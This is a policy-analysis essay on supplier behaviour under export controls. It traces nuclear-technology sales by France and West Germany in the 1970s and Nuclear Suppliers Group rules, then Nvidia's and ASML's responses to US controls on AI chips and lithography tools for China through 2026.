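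Bonn's letters promised Iran only cooperation after consultation in the 1980s. This was much weaker than Brazil's contract for a plant, so the Wilson Center's article goes too far in concluding that Iran got what Brazil had got. The letters did not clearly break the guidelines, which called for restraint, and Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Bonn hid the letters, presumably because it knew how the other suppliers would read them. The Iranian revolution of 1979 made the promise irrelevant.

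Officials were also unsure whether the London guidelines applied to private firms in West Berlin, which was still formally under American, British and French occupation. The question mattered because one of these firms, Borsig, was involved in a sale to India for producing heavy water.

### Why inspect only what you sell?

The United States wanted suppliers to demand full-scope safeguards, which cover every nuclear facility in the buyer's country, including those it built itself. France and West Germany refused, and the 1978 guidelines required safeguards only on the goods supplied and what came from them.

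Requiring full-scope safeguards would cost a reactor vendor much more business than the limit on reprocessing plants. That limit covered only an accessory, while a full-scope condition would apply to the reactor itself and rule out any customer that wanted to keep even one plant away from inspectors. In the 1970s those customers included Argentina, Brazil, India and Pakistan, which were likely to place a good part of the developing world's reactor orders.

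Buyers did favor suppliers that demanded looser safeguards. Romania's leaders, who wanted to be able to build a weapon at short notice, feared full-scope safeguards most, according to Gheorghe. In the mid-1970s they negotiated with the American company General Atomics for hot cells, shielded chambers in which technicians can extract plutonium from spent fuel. In 1978 they bought the cells from the French firm Ateliers et Chantiers de Bretagne, which offered a better price and less intrusive inspections. Romania used them to separate a little plutonium in 1985. Argentina similarly chose West Germany's KWU over Canada's reactor vendor for its Atucha 2 power station in 1979, after Canada insisted on full-scope safeguards and West Germany did not.

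France also could hardly have insisted that its customers accept what amounted to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspection terms, because it had not signed the treaty and was sceptical of the IAEA's inspections.

Congress went ahead alone in March 1978 with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports and required American consent before a customer could transfer American material to anyone else. The law bound American vendors while French and German competitors remained free to sell on easier terms. But Krause points out that it also affected the many foreign companies that depended on American fuel or licences, making it almost impossible for them to export enrichment or reprocessing technology. Half a century later, American legislators sought similar leverage over allied makers of chip tools.

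### Paris in 1976, Bonn in 1977

France announced in December 1976 that it would authorise no new exports of reprocessing plants. (Sarkar gives the year as 1974, which must be an error, because the government council she credits with the decision did not exist until 1976.) West Germany did the same in June 1977. Neither country applied the decision to its existing contract.

India's nuclear test is the weakest explanation for either decision. It alarmed the Americans, and without it there might have been no London talks. But France and West Germany made their agreements with South Korea, Brazil, Pakistan and Iran after the test. If it had changed their view of the technology, at least one of those sales should have stopped without outside pressure.

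French domestic politics fits the dates much better. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing won the presidency on 19 May 1974, the day after the test, and told Ford that December that he was committed to non-proliferation. His prime minister, Jacques Chirac, sided with the CEA and the exporters. Some of Chirac's fellow Gaullists thought more nuclear powers would be good for France because they would weaken the superpowers' dominance. Chirac resigned in August 1976, and Giscard replaced him with a loyalist, Raymond Barre. Giscard also set up a council that had to approve the CEA's foreign deals, including the loan terms, and the announcement came within months.

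American pressure mattered too, though French ministers wanted to hide it. On 1 October 1976 the new foreign minister, Louis de Guiringaud, told Ford and Kissinger, "We would like it to appear that our policy in this area is independent". He asked for notice of any American statement so that France could speak first. Schmidt could not hide American pressure in this way, because Carter campaigned publicly against the Brazilian sale.

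Sarkar concludes that the United States had more success with France than with West Germany because it could offer France something in return. She calls the result a partial success. Ludlow (2020), in *Article Review 942*, reads her evidence a little more favourably, as showing that the United States was ultimately able to limit both countries' exports. Boston University's *Sarkar Publishes Research Article in Cold War History* links the French shift to the renegotiation of France's nuclear contracts with India, an older customer, between 1974 and 1980.

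Exports mattered more to West Germany, and its economy ministry both favoured them and issued the licences. The French announcement dismayed Bonn. That month a senior German official, Hans Lautenschlager, told the American ambassador that the Brazilian agreement could not be changed but that "something had to be done" about Carter's concerns. Giving up future reprocessing exports was a response that sacrificed little, because KWU kept its contract and France, the competitor most likely to pick up the business, had just stopped seeking new reprocessing exports.

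Krause gives more weight to the London guidelines and the American law of 1978. The law came nine months after Bonn's decision and so cannot have caused it, but it probably helps explain why the decision lasted. Krause writes that the German government never again encouraged companies to sell such technology outside the Western world.

Neither government had to ask its reactor maker to give up a reactor order, which probably made both decisions easier.

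### Does competition spread the bomb?

Gheorghe builds a general theory on cases like these. Her market has three kinds of participant: buyers, some of which want weapons; suppliers, which want market share; and "thwarters", the great powers, which want to stop the spread of weapons. When suppliers compete, a buyer can demand a lower price, a more capable plant or weaker inspections. When they form a cartel, meaning an agreement on what to sell and on what terms, the buyer loses that leverage. Great powers can organise a cartel most easily when there is one of them, less easily when there are two, and least easily when there are several. Hostility between them makes it harder.

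She illustrates the buyer's advantage with the formula for combinations:

C(n, r) = n! / [r! (n − r)!]

A buyer that can set any four of ten suppliers against each other has 210 possible groups of four to choose from. This number overstates the buyer's power, because there are still only ten sellers, but a buyer with one seller has no such choice.

India is her main example of a successful buyer. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow while the Americans were arranging to build a reactor near Bombay. His officials then told the Americans what the Soviet Union could provide. India also let Britain know that it was talking to others, and Britain then supplied the design of India's first research reactor on better terms than France had offered. The plutonium for the 1974 test came from a Canadian reactor and a reprocessing plant that used American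 technology.

Gheorghe traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Of the ten countries that have acquired nuclear weapons, seven did so between 1945 and 1974, when the superpowers were bitter rivals and there was no supplier cartel. Two more acquired them between 1975 and 1990. After the Cold War, North Korea acquired them and South Africa gave them up. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after the London group formed.

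Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, thinks other causes could explain the same trend. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear-weapon-free zones and other agreements accumulated over the period, whatever the balance of power. Suppliers may also have learned from India's test what was unsafe to sell, and would then stay cautious even without a cartel. Her prediction that weapons will spread faster in a world of several great powers would distinguish between the theories, but Early notes that nobody can test it yet.

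The count of seven also overstates the slowdown, because it includes the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had all tested a bomb by 1952, when the nuclear market was barely starting. Without them, four countries acquired weapons in roughly the two decades before 1975 and two in the sixteen years after. That is still a mild slowdown, but with numbers this small, one country more or fewer would change the comparison.

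The South Korean case doesn't clearly show a cartel at work either. France agreed to withdraw before the London guidelines existed, and the threats that swayed Seoul came from the United States and Canada. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* compares the case with Pakistan, Brazil and Iran and finds a mixed record, in which underlying trends in the buyer's country often mattered more than American diplomacy. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2009) uses the supplier's strategic position to explain who provides sensitive assistance. Brazil signed a deal for the whole fuel cycle during the London talks, although a description of Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, counts Brazil among the latecomers blocked by supplier discipline.

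Her theory explains the terms of sale more convincingly than the number of bombs. Competition did get India and Romania better technology with weaker conditions. But she treats each country as a single actor, reasoning that a firm needs a licence to export. This leaves out the disputes between Chirac and Giscard, and between West German ministries, that decided whether firms got a licence.

### Tighter in 1992, looser in 2008

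In 1991, after the Gulf War, the victors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme with foreign help. Under American pressure, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formerly the London club, agreed in 1992 to require full-scope safeguards for new nuclear sales. It also extended its controls to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses.

France and West Germany had resisted this condition for some fifteen years. Scandals helped change the German position. According to Krause, Germany made major reforms to its export law in 1989 and 1992 because a German company was found in 1988 to have supplied a chemical weapons plant in Libya, and revelations about German firms in Iraq followed. The rule also put far fewer sales at risk than before. Reactor orders had dried up after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and German companies had turned to servicing and modernising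 existing plants. Argentina and Brazil accepted inspections of all their facilities in 1991, so vendors no longer had to give up those customers.

In 2001 Siemens merged its nuclear business with that of its former competitor Framatome, forming a company based in Paris with 14,000 employees. Krause sees the merger partly as a way to escape Germany's anti-nuclear regulations, since the company could send German components to France and export them from there.

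India was the largest market that the 1992 rule still closed. In 2005 the Bush administration agreed to reopen nuclear trade with India, which required the consent of Congress and the suppliers' group. The US-India Business Council, a lobby for American companies, including reactor makers, campaigned for the agreement. France and Russia, which also had reactors to sell, supported it in the group. In September 2008 the group exempted India from full-scope safeguards. India opened its civilian reactors to inspectors, but not its military plants.

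The exemption freed every member's vendors at once, so the American companies gained no advantage from having lobbied for it. Russia, which was already building two reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, went on to supply four more there. India set aside sites for French and American reactors, but construction had not begun on any of them by the mid-2020s. A 2010 Indian law that exposed suppliers to claims after an accident had deterred the American vendors.

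The exemption also made the rule harder to defend in other cases. China has supplied reactors to Pakistan, which, like India, is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group has been considering India's membership since 2011, with American and Russian support, but Gheorghe reports that China opposes it and would rather admit Pakistan. Saudi Arabia has been inviting competing offers for reactors and would also like enrichment technology.

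Even the Franco-Korean business has revived modestly. At a summit on 3 April 2026, South Korea's nuclear power company signed a memorandum with a French partner on cooperation across the whole fuel cycle. The French think tank IRIS (2026) used the agreement to reopen the debate on reprocessing.

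## Why has Nvidia resisted chip controls, and what changed in 2026?

The reactor vendors of the 1970s could stop selling reprocessing plants and keep selling reactors to the same customers. Nvidia tried something similar in China, where it sold the best chips American rules still allowed. The company designs graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. It developed them for video games, and researchers later found they suited AI equally well. Other companies, mainly TSMC of Taiwan, manufacture the chips.

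China was a large market for Nvidia but not its main one. The company's annual report, excerpted in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, gives these figures for its fiscal years, which end in late January.

| Fiscal year | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
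| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

The table is only a rough guide to how many chips Chinese users get. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), Nvidia now assigns each sale to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters, not to where it ships the goods. Chips that a Chinese company buys through a Taiwanese server maker therefore count as sales to Taiwan.

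Nvidia's revenue from China doubled in fiscal 2025, although American controls had been in force since October 2022. It fell by about a fifth the next year and then collapsed. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia shipped no Hopper data-centre chips to China, compared with $4.6 billion worth a year earlier. In August it told investors that its forecast assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China. Some trade in weaker products continued. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* puts it at $2.4 billion for the three months to October, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue.

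### Chips built to fit the limit

The American rule of October 2022 covered chips that reached two thresholds, one for computing power and one for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 reached both. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It modified the newer H100 in the same way to make the H800.

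In October 2023 the government dropped the link-speed test and judged chips by their computing power, in total and relative to their size. The new rule blocked the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which computes far more slowly than the H100 but has plenty of fast memory, so it is well suited to running trained models.

By the profit test, these chips were substitutes. They also show why a producer cares where a threshold lies. Nvidia broke no rule by designing chips to the limit, and officials had arguably measured the wrong thing in the first rule. But each redesign gave the government a reason to tighten the limit again.

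In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, equal to a tenth of its revenue for the quarter, for H20s and parts that it had made or ordered and now had little hope of selling. The government later granted some licences, but by the autumn sales under them had reached only about $50 million, according to Game Industry Library (2025).

Chinese officials objected to the weakened chips too. China had approved Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking equipment maker, on certain conditions. Game Industry Library (2026) reports a preliminary finding by Chinese antitrust regulators that Nvidia broke those conditions when it supplied degraded products to comply with American controls. Nvidia could therefore face penalties in China.

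### Permission without sales

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The H200 is the best chip of the Hopper generation and much more powerful than the H20. The newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. The conditions that took effect in January included a cap on volume, independent testing, checks on customers and a 25% payment to the government (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). The same rule made the MI325X, a chip from Nvidia's smaller American rival AMD, eligible for sale.

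By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. These numbers come from licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November. None of the chips had shipped. In its report on the quarter to April, Nvidia said its H200 licences covered "small amounts", which is hard to reconcile with the number approved, even after excluding AMD's share. Nvidia had earned nothing from the licences and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

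The Chinese government wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. Mills reports that in late September its industry ministry asked firms including ByteDance and Alibaba for their plans to buy a new Nvidia workstation chip, information that would help officials manage the country's reliance on American suppliers. The investment firm Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market to fall from roughly 40% in 2025 to about 8% by the end of 2026.

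So American controls do not explain the whole collapse of Nvidia's Chinese revenue. In the spring of 2026 the company had American permission to sell a powerful chip in China but sold none. The earlier controls may have pushed Beijing towards this policy, but the Chinese government had its own reasons to favour domestic suppliers.

### What does a barred buyer cost?

In November 2025, Huang said in Nvidia's autumn results that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (Nvidia 2025). If so, Nvidia can sell the chips it cannot send to China to other customers. The hypothetical chipmaker with other customers waiting lost a little under 6% of its profit this way.

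Nvidia's accounts fit this quite well. In the quarter to April 2026, customers with headquarters outside the United States supplied 22% of its revenue, down from 42% a year earlier. Their spending hardly changed, at about $18 billion, but American customers raised theirs from about $26 billion to $64 billion, so total revenue nearly doubled. In the quarter to October, with China contributing almost nothing, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year before.

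The approved H200 sales would have added little to these totals. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the 880,000 chips, some of them AMD's, would bring in about $26 billion, or roughly three weeks of Nvidia's sales at the October rate. A Chinese sale might also earn less than an American one at the same price, because of the government's 25% share.

Still, a ban can be expensive even for a company that sells everything it makes. Nvidia took the H20 charge because it had built a chip for one market and suddenly lost that market. Also, an H200 made for China may not displace a Blackwell chip made for an American customer, unless the two need the same scarce parts.

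The shortage may also end. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) records that Nvidia's supply commitments, its promises to buy components and manufacturing capacity, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter implies production costs of around $37 billion. If the commitments were all for production, they would cover more than two and a half years at that rate. Nvidia is relying heavily on further growth, and if American demand disappoints, it will have many chips to sell and will want its Chinese customers back.

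### The arguments Nvidia makes

Nvidia and AMD argue that hard restrictions are counterproductive because they speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, a Business Times opinion piece that mostly favours the restrictions, calls this the strongest argument against them, since Huawei would gain a protected home market where it could improve its products. The argument could still be true even though, as Mills points out, it serves both firms' interests.

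Advocates of selling to China also say smuggling shows that controls can be evaded, but doesn't show that tighter ones would work. This is a fair point, but imperfect controls may still slow the buyer down. Supporters of the restrictions cite earlier testimony that China's progress in AI chips has slowed.

It is harder to accept the claim that American companies need revenue from legal sales to China to fund the research that keeps them ahead. Nvidia spent $6.3 billion on research and development in the quarter to April 2026 and $20.2 billion on buying back its shares. In the quarter to October it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. The money it returns to shareholders could replace what Chinese sales contribute to its research budget many times over. The claim may be truer of smaller chip firms.

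Nvidia is also concerned about software. Developers write programs for its chips on a platform called CUDA, and moving those programs to another company's chips takes work. If Chinese developers learn to work on Huawei's platform instead, they may publish free models that run best there, and customers in other countries may follow them. Nvidia's report for the April quarter warns that open-source AI could reduce demand for its products if developers deploy it on competitors' platforms. The warning does not mention China, and companies list many risks in such reports, but it fits what Huang says in public. Unlike the supply argument, the software concern does not depend on whether Nvidia can sell this year's chips.

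### What was Nvidia defending?

Nvidia's lobbying in 2026 is the best evidence of what it most wanted to keep. The AI OVERWATCH Act would write the ban on selling the most advanced chips to China into law and give Congress more say over licences. When the Senate put it into the annual defence bill in July, the administration already barred Blackwell sales. A month later Nvidia forecast no data-centre revenue from China, so the ban would have cost it almost nothing in the short run. Yet according to Mills, Politico reported on 29 September that Nvidia and AMD had stepped up efforts to have such provisions removed or softened.

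Concern about current sales alone would not explain why Nvidia opposed a statute. Nvidia stood to lose the chance of a more favorable decision later, because a president can change an administrative rule in weeks, as Huang had seen with the H200, whereas a statute stays in force until Congress repeals it or it expires. Nvidia probably hoped such a decision would bring future Chinese sales and influence over developers, so its wish for flexible rules is hard to separate from its wish for the Chinese market.

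AMD lobbies alongside Nvidia, even though the two compete for orders and a smaller supplier might welcome a rule that hurts the market leader more. The American limits apply to AMD's chips too, and it had approved Chinese customers of its own to lose.

### The GAIN AI Act

The same preference for flexibility helps explain a 2025 fight over the GAIN AI Act, a bill by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. It would have required chipmakers to offer AI chips to American customers before sending them to China. Nvidia led the campaign against the bill, with support from the White House, even though the bill should have cost it little if every chip was selling anyway, and even less if American customers could already get all they wanted. Congress left the bill out of that year's defence package, and the administration cleared the H200 sales weeks later.

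Unlike most buyer controls, the bill had natural "bootleggers", companies that stood to gain commercially from it. The large cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would have had priority in buying chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft had publicly endorsed the bill and that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff it was in favor. Both companies compete with Alibaba and Tencent, and neither sells AI chips to China.

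Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also backed the bill. It has long argued for chip controls on security grounds. OpenAI's proposals to the White House in March 2025 would have kept China barred while making it easier to sell American AI to friendly countries. Both laboratories could expect to gain from controls, which would leave them more chips and hold back their Chinese competitors.

Cloud companies support controls selectively. Microsoft approved of a rule that limited other companies' expansion, but early in 2025 it had asked the Trump administration to loosen one that would have limited its own. That Biden-era rule would have capped chip exports to much of the world, including countries where Microsoft was building data centres. Cloud companies would probably be less supportive of limits on renting computing power to Chinese customers, at least if they have such customers.

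Banks lost even with these allies. Nvidia had much more at stake in the bill than any one of its customers, and they depended on it for chips. It also finances some of them. In the quarter to April 2026, it invested $18.6 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds, including makers of AI models that may use its products. Such funding is unlikely to encourage them to oppose Nvidia in public.

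When Huang testified in December 2026 that the best chips should go to American companies, Banks reminded him that he had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States. Huang said he did not recall the remark and did not know the bill's details. Eastland confirms that Huang made the remark to reporters at the Capitol a year earlier.

### The lobbying

Banks also said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill. That overstates it, because Nvidia spent about that much on all its federal lobbying in 2025. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* uses disclosures to trace the company's growth from $90,000 and four lobbyists in 2022 to nearly $5 million and 34 lobbyists in 2025. The sum is still tiny for Nvidia, which took in $5 million about every 12 minutes that year.

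Nvidia also worked through the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose board includes the heads of several large chipmakers and, since 2018, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. The association spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, the most in its history, and listed the Commerce Department as its top priority. CBS News reports that Teter directed a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million. Nvidia and the association together spent less than $7 million in 2025, so the larger figure presumably covers several years.

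CBS News does not name the people who made the more serious claims. A former official of the association said that Teter had come to dominate it, and that Nvidia had vetoed even a phrase recognising the government's national security concerns. A former Commerce official said that the department now prioritised Nvidia's success over national security. The former officials may have grudges, and readers cannot check their accounts.

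Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations made a narrower claim on the record, that the association had strongly opposed bills to tighten chip controls. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that Teter "is forthright and engages in respectful back-and-forth" and that the company works across the industry to comply with the rules. The association and the department did not respond to CBS News.

Lobbying disclosures also leave out a chief executive's access to the president. Huang told senators that he had given $25 million towards a ballroom Trump is building at the White House and had attended a $1 million dinner at Trump's Florida club, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says the gift came months before the H200 approval. The timing is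 suggestive, but it doesn't show that the gift led to the approval.

### Megaspeed

Nvidia's influence in Washington suffered badly in the autumn of 2026 because of one of its customers, Megaspeed. The Singapore-based cloud company bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, and American officials suspect it helped divert restricted ones to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, Huang testified that he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024". He said Teter put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, after some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. Five months later, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China.

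When pressed on this, Huang said his statements had been truthful because Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips. That is possible, since a blocked inspection does not by itself show that chips were diverted. But the blocked inspection also left Nvidia without some of the evidence it would have needed to rule diversion out. Huang said he could not recall when he had learned about the no-sale list.

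The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which requires American suppliers to obtain a licence, until 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. According to Lau and colleagues, the New York Times reported that Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury had for several months supported listing Megaspeed, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*.

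On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive with a close relationship to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing denies this, and Huang says he does not believe it. He acknowledged the relationship, which he had not reported to Nvidia's board or the government, and resigned on 12 November. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) quotes the chairman, Harvey Jones, ruling out his return. Trump and Vice-President JD Vance then pressed the directors to reinstate him, which they did on 23 November. The board is still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him.

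### The hearings

The House committees questioned Huang on 1 December and Teter the next day. Lawmakers said afterwards that Teter had contradicted Huang. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia had probably had the controls of a video game chip company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Both sessions were closed, so the public has only the lawmakers' descriptions of them.

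In public testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly diverted chips. He said the smuggling happened somewhere among its "customers' customers' customer". Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating, as was the Justice Department.

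His admission weakened Nvidia's case more than anything its opponents had said, because the company had resisted new tracking rules while its chief executive was denying that chips were being diverted. Whether Nvidia broke the law is a separate question. Investigators will want to know what the company chose not to find out, because export law treats deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them.

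### Knowing where the chips are

Nvidia had begun to tighten its own rules before Huang resigned. In early November it was reportedly requiring cloud providers in South-East Asia to join a monitoring programme as a condition of official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) relays a report that foreign cloud providers would have to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. That limit is lenient, since a provider could meet it and still earn almost half its revenue from Chinese customers.

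On 30 November, three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia went further and said it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets a customer verify the identity and location of its chips during Commerce Department audits.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a server at a known place. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of the server. If somebody moved the chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can disconnect the chip, but then it will be missing at the next audit.

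Nvidia introduced its chip-tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 and is now making it compulsory for some customers. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier said that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible, but that objection is now hard to maintain. The software covers just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs so far, fewer than the number of chips the government approved for Tencent alone. Nvidia will also inspect equipment at customers' premises but has not disclosed any penalties for those who refuse to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

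Location checks also do not stop remote access, in which a Chinese developer rents a chip that stays in Malaysia or Singapore. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, complained about this in his opening statement (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia's accounts do not show how much of its revenue depends on such rentals. Limits on them could cost Nvidia more than a ban on direct sales to China, because it already expects almost no revenue from those sales.

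### How far has Nvidia moved?

IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that, in the same announcement, the company said it was confident that Congress, working with the administration, could set "appropriate limits", including which chips American firms may export to countries of concern and in what quantities. Nvidia also promised to carry out a new Commerce Department rule on remote access and to support legislation that would formally authorise it. It announced a chief compliance officer who would report to Huang and the board. Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns* reports that the board had set up a committee on national security and export controls earlier in November.

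This is a real change for a company that was lobbying against new limits in September, but Nvidia has not said which limits it would accept, even though it has said who should set them. DuPont's commitment was also incomplete in 1975, when it pledged to stop making CFCs without saying who would judge the evidence.

There is little sign that Nvidia's view of the Chinese market has changed, but opposing controls had become riskier. By late November, leaders of both parties wanted new restrictions, and Nvidia could expect harsher ones if it kept refusing. Under the profit test, it had more to gain by avoiding stricter rules, and the sales it would give up were already close to zero. Unlike DuPont, Nvidia had no new product whose sales depended on the rule.

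### The bills in December 2026

Emily Kilcrease, a former trade official quoted by Hindustan Times, said the scandal, the November elections and the approaching annual defence bill had improved the bills' prospects. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and take control in January, which gives Republicans a reason to settle the bills' terms while they still hold the majority.

Eastland reports, citing people familiar with the private talks, that Scott agreed on 3 December to include three measures in the final version of the defence bill: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking tools. These people said that House and Senate leaders had already approved. As of 4 December, neither chamber had voted on the final package and the White House could still lobby for changes. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the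 three measures will probably become law.

By one account, the AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues, writing three days before that account, described the ban in the updated version as permanent. Either the bill changed in between or the two accounts disagree about the same text. In both accounts, the ban starts one generation above the H200. Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 to China, but the Blackwell ban would not by itself prevent a later administration from licensing H200 sales there again.

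The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia's own requirement covers only foreign neoclouds, but the Act's would apply to exporters generally, including AMD, so Nvidia would no longer risk losing customers to a competitor with looser requirements.

Under another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, Commerce officials could block Chinese companies that try to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*. The Act is not itself one of the three measures, but the AI OVERWATCH Act now contains provisions with the same purpose, backed by Senator Dave McCormick. The Commerce Department took a first step on 16 November with an interim rule aimed at clusters large enough to train advanced models. Before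 the rule appeared, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia computing power abroad while they still could.

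## What do ASML and other toolmakers gain and lose from controls?

Nvidia had almost no data-centre sales left in China when it lobbied against new limits in 2026. ASML, a Dutch company, has much more to lose there, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year. It makes lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon wafers with light. In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would press the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to match American limits on chipmaking tools for China.

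ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which chipmakers use for the most advanced chips. It also makes older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, competing with two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. Nikon makes these too, but Freifeld of Reuters describes ASML as by far the dominant supplier.

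The finest detail that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

detail = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the manufacturing process. With k at 0.3, an immersion machine (193-nanometre light, aperture 1.35) can print details as small as about 43 nanometres, and a standard EUV machine (13.5-nanometre light, aperture 0.33) about 12 nanometres.

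A chipmaker without EUV can still make finer patterns by exposing the same wafer several times. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology site IO+, reports that Chinese engineers have made advanced chips this way. The method costs more and spoils more chips, but Huawei uses it for its Ascend AI chips. ASML could therefore still sell immersion DUV machines as a substitute to customers barred from buying EUV.

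### The Dutch and Japanese controls

In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute. ASML has never shipped one there, as Stanciuc notes in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). No competitor could take the order because only ASML makes EUV machines.

Controls on DUV machines came four years later. In March 2023 the Dutch government told the lower house of parliament that national and international security required it to control more chipmaking equipment. From September ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its newer immersion machines. Japan had begun requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July, so Nikon could not simply take ASML's place. The United States then used its own rules to stop ASML from selling some older immersion machines to advanced Chinese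 factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines.

The Dutch government, in a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, described its controls as neutral between countries, proportionate and designed to disturb the market as little as possible. Officials judge each licence application separately. ASML therefore still had a good deal to sell in China. *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (Van Gerven, 2026) describes its exports of immersion machines to China as only partially restricted, and Chinese factories could buy most of its simpler "dry" DUV machines without a licence.

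### Why sales to China rose as the limits tightened

China's share of ASML's business nearly tripled in the two years after the American controls of October 2022. The company's annual results give these shares of its machine sales:

| Year | China's share of ASML's machine sales |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% |
| 2023 | 29% |
| 2024 | 41% |
| 2025 | 33% |

China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's total revenue in 2025, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. ASML expects that share to be about 20% in 2026, a fall of about nine percentage points. The fall looks like thirteen points when journalists and politicians quote China's 2025 share of machine sales as a share of total revenue, as they often do. ASML counts its income from servicing and upgrades separately from machine sales, as the figures in heise online's *Lithography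 systems* show.

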